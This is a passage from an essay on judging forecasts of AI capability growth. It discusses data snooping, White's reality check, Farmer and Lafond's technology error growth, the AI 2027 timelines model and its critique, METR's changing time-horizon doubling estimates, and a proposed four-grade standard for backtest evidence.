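years. Their example is that a researcher with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent strategies if a Sharpe ratio of 1 is to mean anything. The figure is right, since the formula gives 2.24 for 45 strategies and 2.24² is 5.0. With two years of data the limit is seven.

Among 45 worthless strategies, the best has an expected ratio of 1, but the chance that any of them reaches 1 is about 44%. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they say that a researcher who exceeds the limit is almost guaranteed to find a worthless strategy with a ratio of 1. They also call the minimum length necessary but not sufficient, because a longer backtest can still mislead.

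One demonstration searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on 1,000 randomly generated daily prices. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% probability that the rule's true Sharpe ratio was below zero, although the prices contained no pattern.

The formula also applies to forecasts if we replace years with independent outcomes, and the Sharpe ratio with a method's average advantage over the baseline, measured in standard deviations of the loss differential. If a researcher tries 20 methods that are no better than the baseline, they need about 14 independent outcomes to keep the best scorer's expected apparent advantage down to half a standard deviation. With METR's three non-overlapping one-year outcomes, that advantage would be about 1.1 standard deviations. For comparison, the survey median beat a no-change forecast by 1.4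 standard deviations.

### Choices that work like extra trials

Few forecasters of AI progress run 8,800 versions of a method, but they make many small decisions that have the same effect. Bailey and colleagues note that seven on/off choices produce 128 versions, the best of which has an expected advantage of over 2.6 standard errors if the versions are independent. A forecaster extending METR's trend could easily face seven:

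- an exponential or a faster curve;
- data from 2019 or from 2023;
- the 50% or the 80% time horizon;
- the old or the new tasks;
- frontier models only or all models;
- errors in minutes or in doublings;
- a lead time of six months or a year.

Many of the 128 versions would give similar forecasts, so there are fewer than 128 independent trials. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating their number with principal component analysis, the technique behind the PC-1 measure described earlier.

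The choice of curve is the hardest choice to count. A researcher who sees on a plot that the points bend upwards, and then fits a curve that does the same, has run one regression but has already rejected several other curves by eye.

The choice of start date can matter as much as the choice of curve. If METR's trends since 2019, 2023 and 2024 each continued for a year, the time horizon would grow by factors of 3.6, 6.9 and 17, respectively. A tester who already knows the result can pick the start date whose trend comes closest to it and give a plausible reason for the choice. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Inoue and Rossi warn that trying one window (the span of data used to fit the forecast) after another is itself data snooping. They propose tests that judge a method over a wide range of window sizes at once.

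A tester can also choose the benchmark. The forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues made for the end of 2025 missed by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 40 on RE-Bench. They published both results, but reporting only the first would have made the same method look reliable.

Testers have a respectable reason to leave out benchmarks that AI models have saturated, since a score near 100% no longer separates good models from better ones. But these are also the benchmarks on which growth slowed, so removing them favours methods that assume growth won't slow. Suppose a straight-line forecast misses by 5 points on six benchmarks and by 20 points on four that levelled off. Its average error is 11 points on all ten, but 5 points if the four are removed. The tester can avoid this bias by fixing the list of benchmarks at the forecast origin, when nobody knows which ones will level off.

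### Information from after the forecast origin

A backtest is also too easy if the method uses information that a forecaster could not have had at the time. This is called data leakage, and revised data are a common source of it.

For example, METR revised its tasks in January 2026, which changed its estimates for older models. In August 2025, a forecaster comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 would have used METR's time horizons of 5.4 and 138 minutes, which imply a doubling time of 188 days. The current data give 3.5 and 214 minutes, and a doubling time of 148 days. As in the earlier comparison of the two task sets, revised data can make a method's errors smaller or larger, but either way they are not the errors a forecaster would have made. Testers need a copy of the data as they stood at each origin.

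Leakage can also come through the design of the method. Developers turned to reasoning models in late 2024, so a method that lets the trend steepen at that point will do well in a backtest from early 2024, even if it is fitted only to data available in early 2024. But no forecaster at the time could have known when the trend would steepen.

### Correcting for the search

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which multiplies the p-value by the number of methods tried. It is very strict in small samples. Correcting for 20 methods raises the paired t-test's threshold from 2.78 to 6.8 for five errors, and from 4.30 to 20 for three. It is also stricter than necessary when the methods are similar.

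White's reality check takes the resemblance into account. It tests the hypothesis that the best method found in a search is no better than the baseline, in four steps:

1. For each method $k$, calculate its average advantage over the baseline on the $n$ outcomes, $\bar f_k$, and take the largest, $V=\max_k \sqrt n\,\bar f_k$.
2. Draw $n$ outcomes at random from the record, with replacement, using the same draw for every method. If neighbouring errors are correlated, draw blocks of neighbouring outcomes.
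3. Calculate each method's average advantage in the draw, $\bar f_k^*$, and take $V^*=\max_k \sqrt n\,(\bar f_k^*-\bar f_k)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 500 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of draws in which $V^*$ exceeds $V$.

Subtracting $\bar f_k$ removes each method's apparent advantage, so $V^*$ measures how far ahead the best method would get by luck alone. All methods use the same draw, so two near-identical methods get similar results and count as little more than one trial.

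White tried the test on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. He built 3,654 forecasting models, each using three of 29 indicators that traders use, and compared them with a constant forecast on 758 days. Evaluated as if it were the only model tried, the best model had a p-value of 0.107, which some would call borderline. After accounting for the search over all the models, the p-value was 0.367.

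White's proof that the test is valid applies to long records. With only three outcomes, there are 27 equally likely draws. If only one method is tested and it beats the baseline on all three outcomes, at most one draw gives a $V^*$ above $V$, so the p-value is at most 3.7% and a test at the 5% level rejects. But a method with even odds on each outcome beats the baseline on all three one time in eight, so the test gives a false alarm at least 12.5% of the time, even with no search over methods.

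Hansen (2003), in *Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses*, advises against using the test in its original form because of another weakness. White's calculation treats every method as exactly as good as the baseline, so adding a few very poor methods with erratic errors can make $V^*$ larger and hide a method that is better. Someone could defend a weak baseline by deliberately including such methods. Hansen's remedy divides each method's advantage by its standard error and uses the data to discount methods that are clearly worse than the baseline. The improvement is small when there are only a handful of forecast errors, because the standard errors are unreliable and few methods are clearly worse.

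Both tests assume that the baseline is not a special case of any competing method, so neither suits a comparison of an exponential trend with a more general curve that includes it. They also need the errors of every method that anyone tried. White shows that researchers can continue one another's search by passing on a short list of numbers. Nobody keeps such a list for METR's series, although anyone can download the data and fit a curve.

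### Does holding data back help?

Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue that hiding the latest data from the method does not protect against this. The researcher can still see how the method did on the hidden data, change the method, and try again. Even without a deliberate search, if several researchers each try one idea and journals publish only the successes, the published results are as misleading as if one person had tried every idea and reported only the successes.

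Like Diebold, they argue that holding data back wastes information. They compared full-sample and held-out tests of whether one variable helps to predict another in a simple regression. When all tests had the same rate of false alarms, a one-sided t-test on the full sample detected a real relationship more often than any of the four held-out tests, wherever they split the data. This remained true when they allowed for a search over two candidate variables. A two-sided full-sample test also did better without a search, but with a search it sometimes lost to a held-out test that refitted the model at each step. *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* (2015) similarly shows that such held-out comparisons amount to testing simple hypotheses about a model's parameters, which conventional tests could check with more power.

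There is still a good case for holding data back when forecasting AI progress. Inoue and Kilian asked whether a relationship exists, which they distinguish from choosing the method that forecasts best. People planning safeguards want to know how far a forecast is likely to miss, and in-sample fit understates this. Inoue and Kilian's corrected thresholds also require linear models, because the number of nonlinear curves a researcher could try is unlimited. And a full-sample test can detect a relationship that held for only part of the record, which is useful for learning whether it ever existed but not for extending it into next year. Inoue and Kilian say that they are criticising the uncritical use of held-out tests, and that such tests seem well suited to some real-time forecasting problems.

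Data that do not exist yet are hidden from the researcher as well. Bailey and colleagues describe two analysts, Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the following six months of data. They called this "model sequestration". It is a live forecast in which the analyst commits to a method instead of a number, and it allows only one attempt.

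### The AI 2027 timelines model

AI 2027 was published in April 2025 with a model that forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, and much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended METR's 80% time horizon from a starting value of 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave 40% to 45% probability to an exponential trend and about the same to a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

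A computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym examined the model's code two months later. The resulting critique, by titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, begins with the shape of the superexponential curve. With first doubling time $T_0$ and a reduction of $\alpha$ per doubling, the time horizon after $t$ months is

$$H(t)=H_0\cdot 2^{\,n(t)},\qquad n(t)=\frac{\ln(1-\alpha t/T_0)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

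The time horizon becomes infinite when $t$ reaches $T_0/\alpha$, which is 45 months here, whatever the starting value $H_0$. A reader who changed $H_0$ from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still got a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder, with the most likely date in 2026. The forecast depends mainly on $T_0$ and $\alpha$, and it used an $\alpha$ of 10% with no uncertainty and little justification.

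The authors replied that a lower starting value should come with a longer doubling time, because they think doublings get easier as capability increases, not as time passes. That is a fair answer to the nanosecond experiment, but it is not evidence for the 10%. They had already added uncertainty about $\alpha$ in an update.

The critique's most productive step was to run the model backwards from 2025, which the authors had not done. The median superexponential curve did not match METR's earlier data. The model's factor for how much AI speeds up AI research started at 1.1 and fell to about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. But one of the authors had estimated that these tools made progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

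The authors traced this to a bug. The code should have interpolated the speed-up above 1 on a log scale, from 0.1 at the start to 7.5 for a superhuman coder, and then added 1. Instead it interpolated the whole factor, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway through the simulation, this gave a factor of √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, instead of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Fixing this bug alone moved the median date nine months later.

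Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the authors' own moved this version's median from August 2027 to November 2029, using the settings of one author, Eli Lifland. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These shifts came from changes to the model, so its original median had depended heavily on untested details.

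Fixing the bug made the superexponential curve fit the past much better and the exponential one fit worse. The authors attributed the good fit largely to luck, and said they would have found the bug if they had checked the model against the past before publishing. The improvement is weak evidence for the superexponential curve, because by then they had seen the data and the failure. But even a crude backtest is worth running, because it can reveal a coding error when it is far too small to rank two methods.

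Other objections concerned a graph that the authors used to present their forecast. It left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because they considered time horizons that short to be meaningless, but titotal asked why GPT-3's two-second horizon was excluded when GPT-3.5's eight-second horizon was not, and pointed out that the curve looked worse with the missing points included. The curve also did not come from their forecasting model. The authors agreed that they should have used one that did, and later found a bug in the curve. They maintained that the model's own curve would have made METR's new results look like stronger support for their forecast.

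The second version of the model started from RE-Bench, the machine learning benchmark described earlier, and assumed that scores would follow an S-shaped curve levelling off at 2.0, a ceiling the authors had guessed. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out close to the best score at the time, around 0.6. The best score reached 1.13 by the end of the year, so the fitted ceiling was far too low. This supports titotal's point that early data can't reveal where such a curve will flatten. The authors defended their guess as an informed judgement, but conceded that the RE-Bench step added little and dropped it from their next model. The simulation had not used the fitted curve directly anyway, because each forecaster had entered a date by judgement.

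The authors agreed that their case for superexponential growth had been underdeveloped and that curves that diverge widely in later years can all fit METR's data, but they said they should have given such growth a probability above 45%. Their main argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. They also expect the skills needed for very long tasks, such as planning and noticing mistakes, to carry over between tasks more than specialised knowledge does. titotal thought there were too few data to support this, since METR's series had 11 points and the full model had at least nine parameters. The authors replied that leaving a factor out only means adjusting for it by intuition afterwards.

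The months since then provide a small live test of the two curves. On the superexponential curve, the doubling time shrinks by $\alpha$ months every month, so it should have fallen from 4.5 months in April 2025 to about 2.5 in November 2026, even without any speed-up from AI research tools. On the exponential curve, it stays at 4.5. METR's November estimate was 3.6 months, almost midway between them, although it was for a 50% success rate and on new tasks. The shorter doubling time fits the superexponential forecast, but it also fits titotal's alternative, a single step up to a faster exponential.

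## Does accuracy months ahead say anything about years ahead?

The backtests described so far cover short lead times. Pimpale and colleagues' test windows lasted two or three months, and the small backtest in the first section looked 51 to 113 days ahead. Planners need forecasts that look further ahead. Kwa and colleagues, for example, forecast that AI would reach a one-month time horizon three to six years after their data ended.

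A method that forecasts well over a few months can still miss badly over several years. Chance events move a series off its trend, and their effects add up. The forecaster also estimates the growth rate from a short record, and the effect of the error in that estimate grows with every year of extrapolation. Finally, the growth rate itself can change after the forecast is made.

### How error grows with lead time

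Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors from noise and from a misestimated growth rate should be. Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of some quantity in year $t$. They assume that it follows a random walk with drift:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the true growth rate and $n_t$ is an independent shock with variance $K^2$. The forecaster estimates $\mu$ by the average of the last $m$ steps, $\hat\mu$, and extends it $\tau$ years ahead. This is the constant-growth baseline. The outcome minus the forecast is

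$$\mathcal{E}=\tau(\mu-\hat\mu)+\sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau}n_i$$

The sum contains $\tau$ independent future shocks, so its variance is $\tau K^2$. The estimate $\hat\mu$ averages $m$ past shocks, so its variance is $K^2/m$, and multiplying it by $\tau$ multiplies the variance by $\tau^2$. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathcal{E})=K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

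The table applies this to a forecaster with five yearly steps of data. The three-month horizon counts as a quarter of a step.

| Lead time | Variance from new shocks | Variance from the growth rate | Total variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 K² | 0.01 K² | 0.26 K² | 0.5 K |
| 1 year | 1 K² | 0.2 K² | 1.2 K² | 1.1 K |
| 2 years | 2 K² | 0.8 K² | 2.8 K² | 1.7 K |
| 5 years | 5 K² | 5 K² | 10 K² | 3.2 K |

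Error in the growth rate causes about 5% of the variance in forecast error at three months and half of it at five years. A three-month backtest therefore mostly measures noise, and a forecaster who has the growth rate badly wrong can pass it.

Running many short tests does not solve this problem. Suppose a forecaster claims a fixed growth rate and a tester checks it on eight consecutive quarters. The eight errors add up to the actual growth over the two years minus the claimed growth, because the intermediate values cancel. The eight tests therefore check the growth rate no better than one two-year test would.

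The five METR records used throughout give a rough estimate of $K$ for AI. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 6.5 times in 2.7 years, or 2.4 times a year. The variation of the four steps between records around that pace, adjusted for their different lengths, gives a $K$ of about 1.1 doublings. The typical error is then a factor of 1.5 at three months, 2.4 at one year and 6.7 at three years. Because there are only four steps, a 95% interval has to extend 3.2 typical errors in each direction, which is a factor of 16 at one year and about 400 at three years.

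Those ranges are probably too wide. The jump from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 in 51 days accounts for over 90% of the estimated variance, and some of it is probably measurement error, which does not accumulate. But with the same $K$, evidence about growth rates builds up slowly. A four-month doubling time means 1.3 more doublings a year than a seven-month one. After $T$ years the gap between them is $1.3T$ doublings and the noise is $1.1\sqrt{T}$, so the gap reaches twice the noise only after almost three years.

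The regression behind METR's own trend line assumes that a departure from the line has no effect on later values, unlike in a random walk. With six yearly data points, the typical error of such a regression is only 1.5 times as large five years ahead as it is one year ahead, compared with 2.9 times for the random walk. Farmer and Lafond could not tell which assumption was right for most of their series, which were too short for the standard tests. They preferred the random walk because it gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short lead times.

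### Testing on many technologies at once

A single short series cannot show whether the formula holds several years ahead, so researchers who study technology costs have combined many series.

In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues backtested several proposed laws of technological progress on the costs of 62 technologies and compared the errors. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year, while Wright's law holds that it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law did best and Moore's law was "not far behind", according to the paper's abstract, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). The square root of the error in log cost grew linearly with lead time, typically by 2.5% a year, so each additional year added more error than the one before.

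The two laws are hard to separate because production of most technologies also grows roughly exponentially. If production doubles every three years, a fixed percentage fall in cost with each doubling is also a fixed percentage fall every three years. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that in the vast majority of cases the two laws' forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. AI forecasters face the same choice between using release date and using training compute, and for the same reason a few outcomes are unlikely to settle it.

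Farmer and Lafond used a similar database covering 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. They removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear power. For each of the other 53, they ran a rolling-origin test, fitting the growth rate to the previous five yearly changes and forecasting up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts in total.

A 10% error is large for milk, whose price is steady, but small for computer memory. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's estimated $K$ and by $\sqrt{\tau+\tau^2/m}$. If the random walk model is right, all the rescaled errors follow one distribution, Student's t with $m-1$ degrees of freedom, whatever the technology or lead time. Because the forecasts overlap heavily and so aren't independent, Farmer and Lafond simulated the whole dataset thousands of times and checked whether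 the real errors looked like the simulated ones.

The errors grew with lead time in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond explain the difference by correlation between successive shocks, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another:

$$y_t-y_{t-1}=\mu+v_t+\theta v_{t-1}$$

Farmer and Lafond's simulated errors matched the real ones at almost every lead time when they set $\theta=0.63$, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.45 between shocks in neighbouring years. The errors clearly did not match when the shocks were uncorrelated. But Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors. The average of the values estimated from individual technologies was only about 0.25, and their test rejected that value. They could not establish that the model was correctly specified.

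Their result is still the best evidence that simple extrapolation can work years ahead with errors of a known size. Some of the 53 trends changed during the record, so the errors already reflect such changes. Errors also fell as the fitting window grew from 4 to 16 years, as expected if growth rates are fairly stable. Beyond 11 years, actual progress tended to be slower than forecast.

The choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used the full record to decide which technologies were improving, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have known that nuclear power would become more expensive. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and many of their series come from a single book published in 1972. These series cover similar years and were affected by the same shocks, such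 as changes in energy prices. Farmer and Lafond checked that random halves of the technologies gave similar results, but a random half has the same bias towards chemicals.

### What pooling can do for a short series

In pooling, each technology keeps its own growth rate and its own $K$, and all of them share one rule for how errors grow. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes to estimate that prices fell by about 10% a year. The other technologies did not change that central forecast, but they supplied the value of $\theta$ and the grounds for trusting the width of the interval. That interval implied a chance of about 5% that panels in 2030 would cost at least as much as in 2013.

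METR's series has only three non-overlapping one-year outcomes, so a well-tested rule for how forecast errors grow with the horizon would be valuable. Whether AI belongs in the pool of technologies used to test such a rule depends on how much it resembles them, and it differs from them in several ways.

The most obvious difference is the growth rate. METR's time horizon has grown by a factor of 6.9 a year since 2023, whereas DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the pool, became cheaper by a factor of 2.3 a year. Outside computing hardware and DNA sequencing, no cost in the pool fell by more than about 12% a year. Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies are also noisier, with $K$ roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. Extending that line to the growth of the five METR records gives a $K$ of 1.9 doublings, which raises the typical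 error three years ahead from a factor of 6.7 to a factor of 26. This is a guess, because it extends the line to twice the fastest rate in the data. But the estimate of 1.1 doublings is no better, because the four steps between records are compatible with any value from 0.6 to 4.

Time horizons also differ from the unit costs that Farmer and Lafond studied. They chose unit cost because it is comparable across technologies, though they still worried about goods such as television sets that improved as they became cheaper. METR changes its tasks as AI models improve, so a time horizon has no fixed unit. AI models also now help build their successors, whereas none of the technologies in the pool helps much with its own development. If this help speeds up progress, errors will grow faster with lead time than they did for those technologies.

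The pool is therefore more useful for setting a minimum width for AI forecasts than for producing well-calibrated intervals. A forecaster whose interval three or five years ahead is narrower than $K\sqrt{\tau+\tau^2/m}$ implies is claiming that AI is more predictable than chemicals and television sets were, and should explain why.

### A compute trend that did not last

In May 2018, OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, which reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The total increase of more than 300,000-fold made the trend look well established.

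The OpenAI trend, in which training compute doubles every 3.4 months, is growth of 11.5 times a year. Epoch AI estimates growth of 4.4 times a year for notable models since 2010. The two rates differ by a factor of 2.6 after one year. After seven years, the OpenAI trend gives growth of 27 million times and the Epoch AI rate gives 32,000 times, which is a difference of more than 800-fold.

Forecasters in 2018 could have used simple cost arithmetic to see that the trend might not last. If hardware delivered 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, spending on the largest run would have had to rise about eightfold a year to keep up with the trend. A run that cost $1 million in 2018 would then have cost roughly $38 billion in 2023. A backtest from 2016 or 2017 could not have revealed this limit on spending, because companies were still far from it.

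It is unclear how much of the miss came from a real slowdown. Epoch AI's slower rate covers the years OpenAI studied, although for a wider group of models. The largest run in OpenAI's data was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind trained on games against itself with an unusually large amount of compute. One extreme value near the end of a five-year record can raise the fitted growth rate a lot. So OpenAI's rate was probably too high from the start, and growth in compute for the largest runs may also have slowed.

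### How METR's doubling time changed

METR's series changed in the other direction. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025. They also ran a test backwards and found that the trend from 2023 to 2025, without the shortest tasks, agreed with the trend since 2019. But o3 was already above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), and the 2024 models alone gave a shorter doubling time.

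| Estimate | AI models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2024 only | 143 days |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | public models, on new and harder tasks | about 110 days (3.6 months) |

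Estimates for single years were no steadier. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point.

In March 2025, a forecaster could reasonably have assumed that time horizons doubled every seven months or about every four. The next table extends both trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon METR then estimated at 56 minutes, and compares them with METR's later measurements.

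| Date and record | Lead time | Seven-month trend | Four-month trend | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, GPT-5 | 5 months | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours (1.1 to 4.7) |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 months | 2.3 hours | 4.4 hours | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21) |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 months | 2.9 hours | 6.7 hours | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66), changed tasks |
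| November 2026, best public models | 21 months | 7.3 hours | 34 hours | up to 27 hours, new tasks |

Five and nine months ahead, METR's intervals contained both forecasts, so neither result ruled out either trend. Only the result for Opus 4.6, almost a year after the forecast origin, was clearly too high for the seven-month trend. By November 2026 the two forecasts differed by a factor of almost five, and the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues report is much closer to the four-month forecast. The 143-day doubling time from the 2024 models gives 20 hours, which is also close to the reported value.

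METR changed its tasks twice, in January and November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the latest update added much longer tasks and open-ended ones, on which AI models did worse. The 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers. None of the AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff scored was useful to them. If the new tasks yield shorter horizons than the old ones would have, the four-month trend was also too slow.

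The seven-month trend missed by 1.9 doublings, which could be noise. With $K$ at 1.1 doublings and six years of data behind the forecast, the typical error at that lead time is 1.6 doublings, so a random walk would produce a miss that large fairly often. However, the estimate of $K$ is high mostly because of o3's sudden jump, which may have marked the start of faster growth. In a random walk model, a change of trend shows up as more noise, so a short series isn't enough to tell whether the miss came from noise or from a change of trend.

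Other measures suggest a real change. Epoch AI compared candidate curves on data it had not used to fit them and found strong evidence that three of four capability metrics accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

A change in trend is also a reason to expect another. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, put growth in time horizons at about three times a year before 2024 and ten times a year since. It predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which developers had been scaling up quickly, took a sizable share of their compute. Growth of ten times a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's November figure, so the slowdown had not appeared by then. The 89-day doubling time from January did not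 hold. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at that rate gives a time horizon of 89 hours for late November, over three times METR's figure, though the two are based on different tasks.

METR estimates that Anthropic has been progressing at about twice its earlier rate, which suggests another speed-up. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. The report adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

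Short tests rarely contain a change in trend. If the growth rate shifts on average once every five years, at unpredictable times, a three-month window has a 5% chance of containing a shift, a one-year window 18%, and a five-year window 63%. A method that assumes constant growth can therefore pass nearly every three-month test and still fail most five-year ones.

### Curves that agree about the past

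Even without a sudden change, a trend may bend gradually. Suppose the true path on a log scale is a gentle parabola, and a straight line fitted to three years of data stays within 0.2 doublings, or 15%, of it. Three months after the data end, the gap between the line and the true path is 0.34 doublings. After three years it is 3.4 doublings, a factor of more than ten. METR's error bars have typically been about one doubling in each direction, so a three-month test would usually miss this bend.

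The 2026 forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* examines how far this applies to METR's data. It gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, which depends on how long the task takes humans but also varies between tasks of the same length. It then compares four curves for ability over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth of the time horizon, a quadratic curve to accelerating growth, and a power law to either faster or slower growth than exponential. In the fourth curve, ability levels off.

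All four curves fitted the data about equally well. Their leave-one-out scores, which measure how well a curve predicts each result when fitted to all the others, differed by at most about six points. Their forecasts differed much more.

| Curve | Reaches one-month tasks (95% interval) | Reaches 125-year tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
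| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The three growing curves give average dates for reaching a one-month time horizon that span ten months. For a horizon of 125 years, a threshold the AI Futures Project has used for automating coding, the average dates span two and a half years. The intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats human task completion times as exactly known. On the exponential curve, the doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

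Leave-one-out scores are an easy test of a trend. When the analyst removes one result, they can still estimate the AI model's ability from its other results, relying little on the curve. Removing the newest AI models entirely would be a harder test, but with so few models it would leave only a handful of errors to compare.

Thomas Kwa, the lead researcher on METR's original paper, replied that METR has data back to 2019, and that the more strongly curved paths would probably fit the earlier years badly. He guessed that an exponential or slightly faster curve would fit best over the whole range. When the post's author added the older data, the scores came even closer together, within about three points. A single smooth curve fit poorly around a kink in the trend, so the longer record did not settle which curve to extend. The analysis found some evidence against growth slower than exponential,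 and almost none for or against a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date.

METR rejects S-shaped curves for its forecasts because growth has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that when such a curve is fitted only to the early, steep part, small changes in the data can change the estimated ceiling a lot. This instability is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it does not show that there is none. Extending a straight line on a log scale assumes that any ceiling lies beyond the range of the forecast.

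Published intervals often leave out this uncertainty about the curve. Ho and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year for growth on their capability scale. After three years, the two ends of that interval imply time horizons that differ by a factor of 11.4, using their conversion. Their forecast for October 2028 runs from 2.6 to 30 weeks, a factor of 11.5. The forecast is therefore about as wide as uncertainty about the growth rate alone would make it, with nothing added for new shocks or a change of trend, although they warn that progress might slow.

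The curves in the 2026 reanalysis will start to separate within about a year. The quadratic curve's central date for AI models mastering one-month tasks is November 2027, while the exponential curve's interval begins in March 2028. Checking these forecasts will require tasks that take a person a month, and as of January 2026 METR had timed people on only a few tasks longer than eight hours.

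## What standard of evidence should a short backtest have to meet?

Researchers use the word "backtest" for very different amounts of evidence. Farmer and Lafond's backtest covered 53 technologies at lead times of up to 20 years. Pimpale and colleagues tested their methods over a few months, then made a forecast eleven months ahead. To distinguish such cases, the standard proposed below ties the strength of a claim to the number of independent outcomes behind it and limits the claim to tested lead times.

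### Four grades of evidence

A method earns the grades in order, so a calibrated method is also fitted, tested and replicated.

| Grade | What the method has done | Minimum number of independent outcomes | Permitted claim | Longest lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | Fits the past data | None | "If the trend since 2023 continues, the value will be X." | Any, if the claim keeps its "if" |
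| Tested | Beat simple baselines from several origins, with the method frozen | 5, all won | "On this series, the method has beaten simple baselines." | The longest with 5 outcomes |
| Replicated | Did so across many series, or in published live forecasts | 10 from backtests or 5 from live forecasts | "The method forecasts quantities like this one better than simple baselines." | The longest with that many outcomes |
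| Calibrated | Also gave intervals with about the promised coverage | 36, with at least 27 inside 80% intervals | "The value has an 80% chance of lying between A and B." | The longest with 36 outcomes |

Almost any curve can earn the lowest grade, which requires only fitting the existing data. titotal drew six curves that all arguably fit METR's data, if the reader accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points. One was METR's own exponential trend, and another levelled off at ten hours. Their predicted dates for reaching a time horizon of a month and a half, at an 80% success rate, ranged from mid-2026, which two of the curves gave, to never. Those two curves have failed, because METR's November figure was only 27 hours, even at a 50% success rate.

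A method counts as tested only if it beats the equal-weight average of the simple baselines, and only if the tester fixed the curve, start date, error measure, baselines and list of series beforehand. The growth rate is still re-estimated at each origin. A method no better than the baseline would win five independent comparisons in a row only 3.1% of the time. With more comparisons, the method can lose a few and still meet a similar standard, since winning at least seven of eight or nine of eleven is about as unlikely.

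Nobody can verify that a tester who already knew the data froze the method honestly. The number of wins should therefore rise with the number of versions tried, $N$. With Bonferroni's correction, a method needs $n$ straight wins, where

$$2^n \ge 20N$$

Each time the number of versions tried doubles, the tester needs one more win, so a tester who tried 20 versions needs nine. Requiring more wins shortens the lead time that can be tested. METR's series allows almost four years of forecasts, starting in early 2023. That is enough for five non-overlapping windows of about nine months each, or nine windows of about five months each.

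Replication shows that a method's success was not peculiar to one series. Ten independent errors are usually enough to reveal an advantage of one standard deviation. Ten correlated benchmarks from a single period are not enough. At a correlation of 0.5, a tester would need about six separate periods. Five wins are enough for live forecasts because nobody can adjust a published forecast. The tester still has to name the method before the outcomes are known, because the best of many published forecasters will look skilled by luck. The AI Digest survey has run for 2025 and 2026, and if it continues every year, its fifth round will resolve at the end of 2029.

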